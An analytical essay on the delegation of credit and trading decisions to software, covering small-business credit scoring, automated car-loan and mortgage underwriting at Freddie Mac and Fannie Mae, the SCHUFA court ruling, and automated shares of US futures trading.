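The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company in 1956 and sold their first scoring system to a lender two years later. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 gave American lenders a legal reason to consider scoring. It prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. A lender that applies one formula to everybody can document its criteria more easily than one that relies on the judgment of hundreds of officers. In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced the general FICO score, calculated from a credit bureau's records. Lenders could buy this score without building a model from their own loans.

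By 1997, as Feldman notes, lenders had spent decades using scores for credit cards and car loans but had only just begun to use them for businesses. Banks had considered business loans too varied to score. A restaurant and a machine shop fail for different reasons, and because banks documented their loans differently, it was hard to pool enough of them to build a model.

Analysts then found that much of the variation did not matter for the smallest loans. The owner's personal credit history predicted fairly well whether the business would repay, perhaps because the same person manages both sets of finances and often mixes them. Fair, Isaac released its first small-business model in 1995, built from more than 5,000 applications from 17 large banks. The most popular version did not require the business's financial statements, which loan officers had traditionally studied closely.

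### How quickly large banks adopted scoring

In January 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed by telephone the lead banks of 190 of the 200 largest American banking organizations. It left out ten that were credit card banks or did hardly any small-business lending. The top 200 held 71% of domestic banking assets. Of the 190, 99 responded. Akhavein, Frame and White (2001) used the answers in *The Diffusion of Financial Innovations* to study which organizations adopted credit scoring and when. They dropped four foreign-owned organizations because they could not find information about the chief executives, which left 95.

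| Year | Banks that began scoring small-business loans | Running total | Share of the 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1993 | 2 | 3 | 3% |
| 1994 | 6 | 9 | 9% |
| 1995 | 9 | 18 | 19% |
| 1996 | 28 | 46 | 48% |
| 1997 (to June) | 9 | 55 | 58% |

(The paper's abstract gives 56 adopters, but its yearly counts add up to 55.)

Half of the adopters started in 1996, the year after Fair, Isaac's model came out. Since 87% of the scoring banks in the survey used an outside vendor's model, the Fair, Isaac release probably explains much of the jump. Before 1995 a bank generally had to build its own model, as Wells Fargo did. The slow start is therefore weak evidence of how willing banks were to use scores, as with the slow start of hybrid corn in the South.

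Feldman cites a Federal Reserve survey from early 1997 that suggests similar or slightly higher adoption. A little over 70% of the respondents, who were senior lending officers at larger banks, reported using scoring for small-business loans. The difference could easily come from the mix of banks, since the very largest were the most likely to use scoring. It could also come from who answered, since nearly half the banks in the Atlanta survey did not respond.

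Akhavein and colleagues modeled how long each bank waited to adopt small-business credit scoring. They estimated that doubling a bank's assets shortened the wait by about 13%, and being in the New York Federal Reserve district by about 31%. Both results are only weakly significant (at the 10% level), and only seven of the 95 organizations were in the New York district. In the published version, Akhavein, Frame and White (2005) report that banks with more branches adopted scoring earlier, and the abstract does not mention assets. Large banks tend to have many branches (the correlation in the 2001 data is 0.80), so 95 banks may be too few to separate the effects of assets and branches.

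In a second model, organizations made up of many separately chartered banks appeared to adopt credit scoring later. A group that leaves lending decisions to its local banks has less use for a central formula. The chief executive's education and tenure made no clear difference in either model. The bank's dependence on small-business loans made no clear difference either, although Akhavein and colleagues had expected the banks that relied most on such loans to gain most from scoring them.

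### What banks let the score decide

By January 1998, 62 of the 99 responding banks (63%) scored small-business loans. Berger and Frame report that 26 of those 62 used the score to approve or reject applications automatically. That was 41.9% of the banks that used scoring and 26% of all respondents.

Even the lower figure is a share of banks, not of decisions. All 62 banks scored loans under $100,000, but only 21% scored any between $250,000 and $1 million. The banks that automated decisions did so mostly for loans under $50,000, according to Padhi, Woosley and Srinivasan, in *Credit Scoring and Small Business Lending in Low- and Moderate-Income Communities*.

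The two groups of banks also differed less than the survey implies. Berger and Frame add that all the banks that followed scores by rule let staff override some of them, and all the banks that relied on discretion had some criteria for automatic rejection. If so, every scoring bank delegated at least a few refusals, and the banks that answered "no" were probably describing their general policy. Automating refusals first would make sense, because in the invented example wrongly refusing a good applicant costs the lender $300, while wrongly approving a bad one costs $3,000.

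Banks that went further had a strong financial reason, since the interest on a small loan can hardly pay for an officer to spend days on the file. Barnett Banks, a Florida company, cut its processing time from more than three weeks to less than a day by scoring applications. By June 1996 Wells Fargo had made over 200,000 loans worth $4 billion, or about $20,000 each, through pre-approved offers to small businesses.

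It is less clear whether automatic decisions led banks to lend more than scores alone did. Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001), in *The Effect of Credit Scoring on Small-Business Lending*, found that scoring was associated with an 8.4% increase in the portfolio share of small-business loans, but could not tie the increase to any particular feature of a bank's scoring programme. Berger, Frame and Miller (2002), in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit*, used three years of data to compare banks that relied on "rules" with banks that relied on "discretion". The growth was mainly among the rules banks, which bought scores from a vendor and used them to make decisions automatically. These banks also rated their loans as riskier on average, while the discretion banks rated theirs as safer.

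This suggests that the rules banks wanted cheaper decisions and accepted some extra losses, while the discretion banks wanted better information about each borrower. It also means that some automated decisions did not replace human ones, because they concerned small, risky loans that a bank would not have considered when a person had to review each one.

Banks gradually began scoring larger loans, though they did not necessarily let the score decide whether to lend. American Banker's *Securitization Likely Next Step for Banks in the Market* reports that the median size of the loans that banks scored rose from $100,000 to $150,000 between industry surveys in 1997 and 1998. A consultant told the newspaper that banks were raising the limit as they became more comfortable.

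Some banks let staff override scores for commercial reasons. Liberty National Bank in Kentucky scored car loans in the mid-1990s but had "no absolutes", an executive said in American Banker's *Scoring Puts Up Higher Numbers*. If a car dealer with strong ties to the bank asked for a loan for a neighbour, the bank would make it. Roughly 40% of its bad loans came from applicants who scored below the cut-off, a group the bank put at 7%. The overrides look costly, but refusing the dealer might have cost the bank all the dealer's other referrals.

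### Community banks kept the officer

Many small banks were using credit scores for business loans by late 2005, even though small banks are supposed to have an advantage in knowing their borrowers personally. Berger, Cowan and Frame (2009), in *The Surprising Use of Credit Scoring in Small Business Lending*, analysed a survey from that time to which 330 of 1,500 banks responded. Of the 299 with assets of no more than $1 billion, 138 (46%) used scores for business loans under $50,000. Most of these looked up the owner's consumer score, and only 20 used a score that included data on the business.

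The small banks adopted scoring gradually, without a surge like that of 1996. Eighteen had started by 1994, and between 7 and 13 more started each year from 1995 to 2004. This fits the explanation that the large banks had been waiting for a model for scoring businesses, since the owner's consumer score was available to all banks the whole time. The earlier survey did not ask about consumer scores, so some large banks may have been using them on business owners well before they adopted "small-business scoring".

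Only 29 of the 299 community banks, about 10%, let scores approve or reject applications automatically, and only 8 did so for loans between $50,000 and $100,000. The 29 appear to be 21% of the 138 banks that used scores, half the rate among large banks seven years earlier. The paper gives 17%, apparently because it added the 29 to the total from its table of banks that used scores only as a supplement. That table has the same totals as the table of all scoring banks, so the 29 were counted twice.

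Community banks that used scores made about 9% more small business loans by value than similar banks that did not, with no clear change in loan quality. The increase seems to have come from the banks that kept human judgment, the opposite of the pattern among large banks. Small banks have fewer applications over which to spread the cost of an automated system, and their officers may know things about local firms that credit bureaus don't record. However, only 29 banks in the sample automated, so the comparison is weak evidence.

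A decade after Fair, Isaac released its first model for scoring business loans, nearly half of the small banks in the survey had adopted scoring. The scores worked well enough to be worth buying, but most of these banks still left the decision to the loan officers they already employed.

### Machines and people on the same car loans

It is hard to tell whether automated or traditional lenders make better decisions by comparing them, because they attract different borrowers. One of the ten largest American car lenders avoided this problem when it introduced automated underwriting in 2013 by randomly assigning each application, with equal probability, to the new system or a human underwriter. The lender therefore delegated about 50% of applications to the system, a share its managers had simply chosen. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed about 2 million of these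 applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to roughly 140,000 loans.

The human underwriters used the lender's guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier and charged the interest rate for that tier. The machine put the applicant's details into a regression equation, as Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix. By 2013, the lender had more than 15 years of loan records, and statisticians had known how to estimate such an equation for decades.

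Loans from the automated system earned 29.1% on the money invested, compared with 26.4% for those from human underwriters, a relative difference of 10.2%. The default rate on the automated system's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, and the interest rate was 0.44 points higher. About 41% of all the loans were still running, so their profits are partly forecasts. But among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original term had ended, the difference in return was nearly the same, at 2.5 points.

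Much of the difference may come from the human underwriters' incentives. The lender competed with others for each loan, and it imposed extra restrictions when the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. To win business, human underwriters appear to have made attractive offers to risky borrowers just below that line. Among loans just under the line, those underwritten by the machine were 8 percentage points less likely to have defaulted after three years. The lender might have achieved part of this improvement by paying its underwriters differently.

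The published version of *Rise of the Machines* (2025) adds the finding that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones. This suggests that automation helps most with difficult loans, yet lenders usually use a scorecard with a middle band, which automates the clear cases and sends the difficult ones to an officer.

That conclusion may not extend to officers who see the score first, because the experiment compared people with a machine and did not test the two together. Costello, Down and Mehta tested the combination in a randomized experiment with 428 lenders that already relied on a machine-generated risk model. According to Jansen and colleagues' summary, human discretion improved somewhat on the machine's recommendations. The car lender's results also may not apply to people with good credit, because its customers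 paid about 19% interest on average and nearly a quarter of them defaulted.

### Upstart and the 90% figure

Upstart, an American company founded in 2012, uses machine learning to assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions. In February 2026, the company said that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart" (Upstart, 2026). This share is much higher than any of the bank surveys imply. Unlike most vendors, Upstart also publishes its definition, so readers can see what the figure excludes.

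Upstart's automated share is a percentage of loans made. In 2025 the company arranged about 1.5 million loans, and 19.4% of legitimate rate requests ended in a loan, which implies about 7.7 million requests. The figure leaves out the other 6.2 million, in which Upstart turned the applicant down or the applicant walked away. The automated share of all requests would be about 17% if people handled all of those, and 98% if software did. The true share is probably close to 98%, because staff are unlikely to have reviewed millions of requests that didn't lead to a loan.

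For personal loans, Upstart's term "fully automated" covers everything from the first request to the payment of the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it covers only the steps through approval, because local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money goes out. "No human intervention" means none by Upstart's own staff, and doesn't take into account any work by the lending bank.

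A small emergency loan counts as much as a large loan in the percentage of loans automated. The number of loans grew by 115% in 2025 while their total value grew by 86%, so the average loan fell from about $8,500 to $7,300. If smaller loans are easier to automate, a shift towards them would raise the percentage even if Upstart handled each kind of loan as before.

Upstart built its business around automated approval and had no long-serving loan officers to replace, so the figure also doesn't show that established lenders have handed over 90% of their decisions. Its partner banks did hand over some decisions, since they rely on its models to lend, but they may still decide the rest of their loans the way they did before. In lending, much of the rise in the share of automated decisions may come from new companies taking business from old ones.

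### When the score is the decision

All these figures depend on being able to tell whether a person or a score made the decision. This was unclear in a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells scores to banks and does not lend money itself. After a lender refused someone a loan because of information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

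The argument mattered because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. That right might not apply if the bank made the decision and one of its employees took part. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

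On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank would be unable to explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

The Court's test is how much the score influences the outcome, while the definition of delegation used for the bank surveys is based on formal approval. Under the ruling, refusals can count as automated even when a loan officer signs them, if the officer does so whenever the score suggests it. By that standard, some of the community banks that used scores only as a supplement may have automated more than they reported. A bank's records could help settle this by showing how often officers decide against the score, although a low rate could mean either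 that they sign out of habit or that the score is usually right.

The ruling does not prohibit credit scoring. The GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene and can contest the outcome. The software may still refuse the loan first, with an officer looking at the file only if the applicant objects.

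## Automated underwriting of American mortgages

The lenders in the small-business surveys set their own cut-off scores. Mortgage lenders had less freedom because many sold their loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, as Duke University (2021) explains. A lender that wanted to sell to them had to meet their standards, and many lenders applied the same standards to loans they meant to keep. In 1995 both companies released software that checked applications automatically. By 2000 lenders were using it for more than half of the loans the two companies bought.

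### Published limits and marginal cases

In the early 1990s, underwriters, the employees who decide whether a loan meets the standards, reviewed each file by hand. Published guidelines capped a few ratios. For example, mortgage payments could normally take up to 28% of the borrower's gross income, and the debt-to-income ratio, the share of gross income that goes to all monthly debt payments, could be up to 36%.

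A file that met every limit was easy to approve. If it missed one, the underwriter had to judge whether another strength, such as a large down payment or a very good credit history, made up for it. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (2019) that few underwriters could learn these trade-offs from experience, because mortgage defaults are so rare that one person seldom sees enough of them.

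### Copying underwriters or studying defaults

Countrywide, a large mortgage company, began developing an underwriting system in 1991 because it had run short of qualified underwriters during a refinancing boom. Its developers observed expert underwriters and turned their decisions into rules. The Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES) went into use in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that two years later CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. If CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide funded it without further review. Otherwise the file went to a human underwriter.

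Early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter also copied existing practice, mostly automating the company's manual guidelines (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*). That practice had evolved over many years and relied heavily on individual experience (Golibersuch, 1995). Copying it makes sense only if experienced underwriters can tell which loans will go bad.

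Freddie Mac instead used records of past loans to estimate which characteristics had preceded default, much as an analyst builds a credit scorecard. It put the results into a system called Loan Prospector, which it began piloting with several lenders in early 1994 and released publicly in 1995.

Loan Prospector's formula was secret, but Freddie Mac also produced a one-page scorecard for a programme aimed at underserved borrowers. It added up "risk units", and a loan with 15 or fewer met the company's standards. Foote and colleagues used it to score some hypothetical loans, including these two:

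| | Loan A | Loan B |
|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 |
| Credit score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 |
| Total risk units | 14 (accept) | 17 (too risky) |

An underwriter who followed the 36% limit strictly would have refused loan A, while loan B would have passed that test easily. The scorecard reversed these results because, in Freddie Mac's data, credit scores predicted default well and debt-to-income ratios predicted it poorly. One explanation is that borrowers tend to default after losing a job or falling ill, and once their income stops, it hardly matters whether the payments used to take 30% of it or 45%.

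Freddie Mac compared the scorecard with its underwriters on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender and later found to be outside its guidelines. Scoring 700 of them took a few hours, and about half passed. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also passed about half, but often different ones. In the loans' first three years, those that failed the scorecard had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed. The loans the underwriters failed did about as well as the ones they passed. John Straka, who described the test in 2000, compared the underwriters' ratings to flipping coins.

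The result probably exaggerates how bad underwriters were in general. A lender had already approved every one of these loans, so the obvious refusals were gone and only the doubtful cases remained, though these were the cases where human judgment was supposed to help. Freddie Mac also had an interest in the outcome, since it was promoting the statistical approach.

### An application in Loan Prospector

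A 1996 article on automated underwriting described Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. Many lenders would have refused the mortgage because the payments would take nearly 45% of Beyler's income.

The lender's employee typed the details of such an application into Loan Prospector on a desktop computer, and the software estimated the risk. Freddie Mac disclosed in 2000 that it considered 14 factors, the most important being the borrower's equity, the type of loan and credit scores. For most loans without government insurance, the lender then received one of two answers. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" meant that an underwriter had to review the file by hand, and could still find the loan eligible. Beyler's lender approved the application in three days.

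An "accept" was therefore a decision delegated to the software, while a loan marked "caution" needed a person's approval. The software could not refuse anyone. CLUES, likewise, could approve a loan by itself but had to refer any loan it did not approve to a person.

Automating approvals first is the reverse of the small-business example, in which it made sense to automate refusals first because a wrong approval cost ten times as much as a wrong refusal. The difference may come from who bore the loss. Once Freddie Mac had agreed to buy a loan, the lender had little reason to check the software's approval, although Freddie Mac could make it buy back a loan that broke the guidelines. Automating approvals also saved more work if most applicants were creditworthy. And an underwriter reviewing a "caution" might find a good explanation that the software could not consider.

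Freddie Mac could increase the share of decisions made by machine by changing the model. Of the loans in the comparison with underwriters, the 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted 44.8%, the 2000 version accepted more than 87%, and the underwriters accepted 51.6%. Loans that the 1995 version accepted became seriously delinquent (90 days late) at about a fifth of the average rate for the whole group. The rate was 70% of the average for loans the 2000 version accepted and 104% for loans the underwriters accepted.

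Gates, Perry and Zorn, who published these results in 2002, attributed the higher acceptance rate to a more accurate tool and to Freddie Mac's growing confidence in it. Freddie Mac also seems to have accepted more risk. Assuming the 2000 version accepted every loan that the 1995 version had, the additional loans became delinquent at about 1.2 times the average rate.

### How quickly lenders adopted the systems

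Johnson and Tzur-Ilan list 26 lenders that were already using one of the two systems when they went on public release in 1995. They also collected figures from the annual reports of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the share of each company's purchases that lenders had processed through its system:

| Year | Fannie Mae (Desktop Underwriter) | Freddie Mac (Loan Prospector) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
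| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

During 1999, Freddie Mac representatives told the trade press that lenders had used Loan Prospector for over 75% of the company's purchases, but its annual report put the share at 50%. Counts of submissions can also be misleading. In 1998, National Mortgage News' *Fannie Offers New Version of DU* reported that more than 750 lenders were making over 30,000 submissions a day and would underwrite more than two million loans that year. At that pace, lenders would make 7.5 million submissions in 250 working days, or nearly four per loan. They must have submitted many files more than once or submitted files for loans that never went ahead.

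Even the annual reports measure only how often lenders used the software, and they count a loan whether the software returned "accept" or "caution". If the software accepted 80% of these loans, for example, a usage rate of 60% would mean that lenders delegated 48% of their loan decisions.

Usage levelled off at a little over 60%. Assuming a ceiling of 65%, the figures for 1997 and 2000 imply that usage took 3.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling for Desktop Underwriter, and 5.3 years for Loan Prospector. These times are short, but they exclude the first two years after release, when most lenders held off using the systems.

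Lenders had practical reasons to wait. In November 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 per loan, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. A representative of the lender InterFirst told a trade magazine, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective". The software did not connect easily to lenders' other systems. Fannie Mae would not accept Loan Prospector's decisions, and Freddie Mac would not accept Desktop Underwriter's, so a lender that wanted to sell loans to both had to pay for both systems.

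The refinancing boom of 1998 made the software more valuable. When mortgage rates fall, many homeowners apply to replace their loans at the same time. Lenders had previously responded by hiring many underwriters, who take years to become good at the job. Software could handle the extra applications without new staff. One lender said that Loan Prospector did not appear to save it money after fees, but conceded that the two companies' systems could cut costs "in volatile periods".

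Usage rose by 13 or 14 percentage points at both companies in 1998 and kept rising in 1999 and 2000. Lenders that had paid to install the software during the boom evidently did not go back to working by hand. However, the boom may not explain all of the increase. *Desktop Underwriter* (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, 1997) describes the statistical rules that Fannie Mae added to its system of that name around 1997. These rules would have made the system more attractive even without the boom.

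Statistical rules were attractive because they let lenders approve more customers. According to a 1996 newspaper report, Loan Prospector had accepted debt-to-income ratios as high as 72%, though generally only for borrowers with other strengths. A lender that underwrote by hand had to turn away some borrowers a competitor with the software could accept. The gap remained in 2018, when Fannie Mae allowed ratios up to 50% through Desktop Underwriter. The limit for manual underwriting was 36% in most cases and 45% for borrowers with good enough credit and savings.

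The plateau at about 60% understates how far automation had gone. Freddie Mac had expected 80 to 85%, but from the late 1990s both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other systems. In 2023 lenders used Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector to underwrite about two-thirds of all new American mortgages, a broader group that includes loans neither company bought.

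### Effects on loans and house prices

Lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to. The early users of both systems automated at about the same time, but at first only those with Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules. This let Johnson and Tzur-Ilan separate the effect of the rules from the effect of automation.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose large loans rose from 20% to 25% of lending among Loan Prospector users and from 20% to 23% among Desktop Underwriter users. Automation, interest rates and the economy affected both groups, so they can explain the shared three-point rise. The additional two points among Loan Prospector users are the estimated effect of the new rules. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without those rules.

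Johnson and Tzur-Ilan applied the method to about 675,000 home-purchase loans from 1992 to 1996, comparing borrowers with similar incomes in the same ZIP code. The new rules raised the share of loans worth more than 2.5 times the borrower's income by about two percentage points from an average of 22%, a relative increase of roughly 10%. In support of their explanation, the researchers found no change in this share among loans that Loan Prospector's rules should have affected little, such as those sold to Fannie Mae or insured by the government. The size of the effect is less certain, because an earlier version of the paper, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), put the increase at around 18%.

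Automation saved little time on loans that closed, which still needed appraisals and paperwork. Early users of Loan Prospector took 3.6 days less to get from application to closing than similar lenders that had neither system, and early users of Desktop Underwriter took 3.0 days less. Refusals sped up more, by about 11 days with Loan Prospector and 6 with Desktop Underwriter, even though Loan Prospector left every refusal to a person. Underwriters may have had more time for difficult files, or they may have started treating a "caution" as a reason to refuse, which would mean the system had more influence over refusals than its formal role suggests.

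Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared house prices across 6,426 ZIP codes, using the share of each local market that the early Loan Prospector lenders had held in 1993, before the software existed. Where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, house prices were about 1.8% higher by 1996. Prices in these places had not been growing faster before 1994. In a similar calculation for comparable lenders that had not adopted either system early, they found no effect.

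The price effect is still hard to reconcile with the effect on individual loans. Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early increased their loans by about 5% of the borrower's income, or 2.5% of a typical loan. If lenders with an extra 4.4% of the market did this, average borrowing in the area would rise by only about 0.1%. Yet the estimates imply it rose by about 4% relative to income. Other local lenders may have loosened their standards to compete, and higher prices would have forced later buyers to borrow more. If these effects don't explain the gap, the market shares must reflect some other difference between these places.

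Sharing a system also made lenders in different places behave more alike. When Freddie Mac changed a rule in Loan Prospector, every lender using the system began applying the new rule. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices in two counties moved together more closely after 1994 if different Loan Prospector lenders had large market shares in both. A one-standard-deviation increase in this link raised the correlation by only about one percentage point. But the effect points to the risk that a mistake in one shared model can affect many markets at once, which does not arise when each underwriter uses their own judgment.

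### The dispute over timing

Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) considered whether automated underwriting contributed to the housing boom that peaked in 2006. Their paper, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, an earlier version of their 2019 paper, concluded that it did not have large effects on house prices. They expected easier credit to raise prices most in low-income neighbourhoods, where more buyers had been unable to borrow enough. But from 1996 to 2002, prices there did not rise relative to those in richer parts of the same cities. One reason may be that landlords sold homes to people who wanted to live in them. In the late 1990s, about 247,000 more homes a year went from renting to owner-occupation than the other way, whereas the net flow is usually toward renting.

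Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object that the new rules increased borrowing at all income levels, so comparing poor neighbourhoods with rich ones could miss their effect. Foote and colleagues find that mortgages grew faster for lower-income borrowers in the 1990s. But that trend was already under way around 1990, before either company released its software, so the software cannot explain all of it.

The other objection is that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems as soon as they came out. Suppose the new rules eventually raised national house prices by 12%, with each lender's contribution spread evenly over the three years after it switched. If every lender had switched in 1995, the full 12% increase would have occurred by the end of 1998. National prices had not yet boomed by then, so assuming immediate adoption implies that the effect was small.

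The usage figures, averaged across the two companies, imply instead that only about one of the 12 percentage points would have arrived by the end of 1998, about six by the end of 2000, and the other six later, during the boom. This assumes that everyone who had used the software by 1997 switched that year. Slow price growth in the late 1990s is therefore much weaker evidence against an effect than it would be if adoption had been immediate.

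Johnson and Tzur-Ilan are clearly right that lenders adopted the software gradually, but this does not show that it caused the boom. They estimate that its spread could account for 16% growth in national house prices between 1993 and 2005, but warn that this depends on strong assumptions, mainly that later adopters had the same effect as the first few lenders. Gradual adoption also makes the software's effect harder to isolate, because much of that effect would have come in the years when, according to Foote and colleagues, buyers and lenders were acting on the belief that prices would keep rising. Records of when each later lender switched could help separate the two explanations, since optimism about house prices is unlikely to have followed lenders' installation dates from town to town.

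## Algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading is the use of software to place, change and cancel orders by rules that people set in advance. A share price can change several times in a second, so a trader who stops to approve each order may miss the opportunity. Trading firms therefore had a reason to delegate that mortgage lenders, whose applicants can wait three days for an answer, did not. The largest American futures exchange requires automated systems to be identified, so researchers can measure their share of trading.

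### What traders handed over

Traders passed four tasks to software, and a firm can delegate any one of them without the others.

| Task | What the software decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Routing an order | Which exchange or other venue receives it | What to trade, how much, when and at what price |
| Splitting a large order | The size and timing of the small orders that make it up | What to trade, the total, the deadline and the price limit |
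| Quoting prices | The prices at which the firm offers to buy and sell | Which products to quote and how much risk to carry |
| Choosing what to trade | What to buy or sell, and when | The strategy, the money behind it and when to switch it off |

Suppose a fund manager wants 100,000 shares of a company that trades at about $50, with 2 million shares changing hands on a normal day. Only a few thousand may be on offer at the best price at any moment, so buying all 100,000 at once would push the price up. The manager gives the order to an algorithm with three instructions: finish today, pay no more than $50.50 a share, and try to match the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). This is the average price of every share traded that day:

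VWAP = Σ(price × shares) / Σ(shares)

To match it, the algorithm buys in proportion to the trading it expects in each part of the day.

| Period | Expected share of the day's trading | Shares to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 10:30 | 25% | 25,000 |
| 10:30 to 11:30 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 11:30 to 12:30 | 11% | 11,000 |
| 12:30 to 1:30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 1:30 to 2:30 | 12% | 12,000 |
| 2:30 to 4:00 | 28% | 28,000 |

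If the small orders average 200 shares, the purchase takes 500 orders. The algorithm chooses the time, size and venue of each one, and whether to pay the seller's price now or bid slightly less and wait. If the price rises above $50.50 at 1:30, the algorithm stops with 60,000 shares bought, and the manager has to decide whether to raise the limit or give up on the rest.

In this case, software places all of the small orders but makes none of the decisions about which company to own. Trading data would normally record the purchase as fully automated, just as if software had also picked the stock. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Dynamics* (2010), a study by CME Group, the operator of the largest American futures exchanges, describes VWAP orders as perhaps one of the first uses of trading algorithms.

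### Automated shares in the futures markets

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or a basket of shares, at a set price on a later date. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) uses CME's transaction records to divide trading into automated, manual and non-electronic. Haynes and Roberts are economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, and published earlier versions in 2015 and 2017. Each of their periods covers two years from 1 November. The earliest column below comes from the CFTC's proposed rule *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), which used the agency's data for roughly the two years before.

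| Product group | 2012–14 | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | Almost 80% | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Equity indices | 67% | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 62% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 47% | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 47% | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture | 38% | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Across all groups combined, the automated share of trading rose from about 65% in 2014–16 to 70% in 2016–18. The share for currencies, which started highest, hardly changed, while the share for metals rose by more than 13 percentage points in two years. These are shares of all contracts traded, including the few that people still traded in pits or arranged privately.

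The first column needs two corrections because the proposed rule, which gives 67% for interest rates and 62% for equities, seems to have swapped the figures. Markets Media's *Agri-Business Not Cowed By Automated Trading* (2017) reports growth of 7.5% for equity indices and 6.9% for interest rates between the first two periods. Working back from the 2014–16 figures gives about 67% for equities and 62% for interest rates.

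The proposed rule also says that automated systems were on "at least one side" of these percentages of volume, but the CFTC probably mislabeled ordinary shares of volume, which count each side of a trade separately. In 2016–18, automated systems were on both sides of 55.3% of volume in E-mini S&P 500 futures, which track the American share index, and on one side of another 35.1%. They were therefore on at least one side of 90.4% of volume, but their ordinary share was 72.9% (55.3 + 35.1/2). For the euro contract, the "at least one side" figure was 94% in 2014–16. If the CFTC's figure of 80% for currencies just before then used the same measure, automated trading would have had to jump implausibly fast.

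Markets Media made a different mistake with farm products, reporting that automated trading of grain and oilseed had risen by 126%. That would put the earlier share at about 22%, far below the CFTC's figure of 38% for agriculture, which is mostly grain and oilseed. An increase *to* 126% of the earlier level would put the earlier share at 39%, close to the CFTC's figure. Automated trading had grown by about a quarter, but the article's readers would have thought it had more than doubled.

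A second CFTC study, by the agency's market intelligence branch, found somewhat higher shares of automated trading. According to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*, the shares were 91% for currency futures and just over two-thirds for livestock. Haynes and Roberts' livestock figure for their last period was 59.5%. Counting trades instead of contracts, or using a later end date, could explain such a gap. Gizmodo's description of the currency trades as having "nary a human involved" is an overstatement, since the fund manager's order for 100,000 shares would also count as automated.

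A few hundred accounts do most of the automated trading. In E-mini S&P 500 futures, Haynes and Roberts counted 424 accounts that handled at least 0.5% of a day's volume at some point in 2016–18, and about 93% of those accounts' large-scale trading was automated. The nearly 116,000 smaller accounts automated about 47% of theirs. The market's automated share can therefore rise because manual traders switch to software or because firms already using it trade more. The data do not separate these causes, but WatersTechnology's *Futures Market Ripe for Algo Providers* suggests that increased trading by existing users mattered a great deal at first. It cites an estimate by the research firm TABB Group that hedge funds would send only 10% of their futures orders through algorithms by the end of 2012, up from 3% a year earlier. Over the next two years, automated systems accounted for more than 60%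 of all futures volume.

### Two exceptions

The first exception is the spread trade, in which a trader buys one contract and sells a related one in a single transaction. In 2016–18, machines accounted for 77% of the volume in ordinary E-mini S&P 500 trades but only 32% in spreads. Many spread trades move a position from an expiring contract to the next one. An investor has to do this every few months but can choose when, so a few seconds matter little. About 87% of the spread volume came from orders that had waited longer than a minute for a match, compared with about 17% for ordinary trades.

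Spreads are traded manually in some markets, but in crude oil, where they make up nearly half of the volume, the automated share was about 65%, not far below the 76% for ordinary trades. Oil traders use spreads to bet on the difference between prices at different dates, and this trading can itself be fast.

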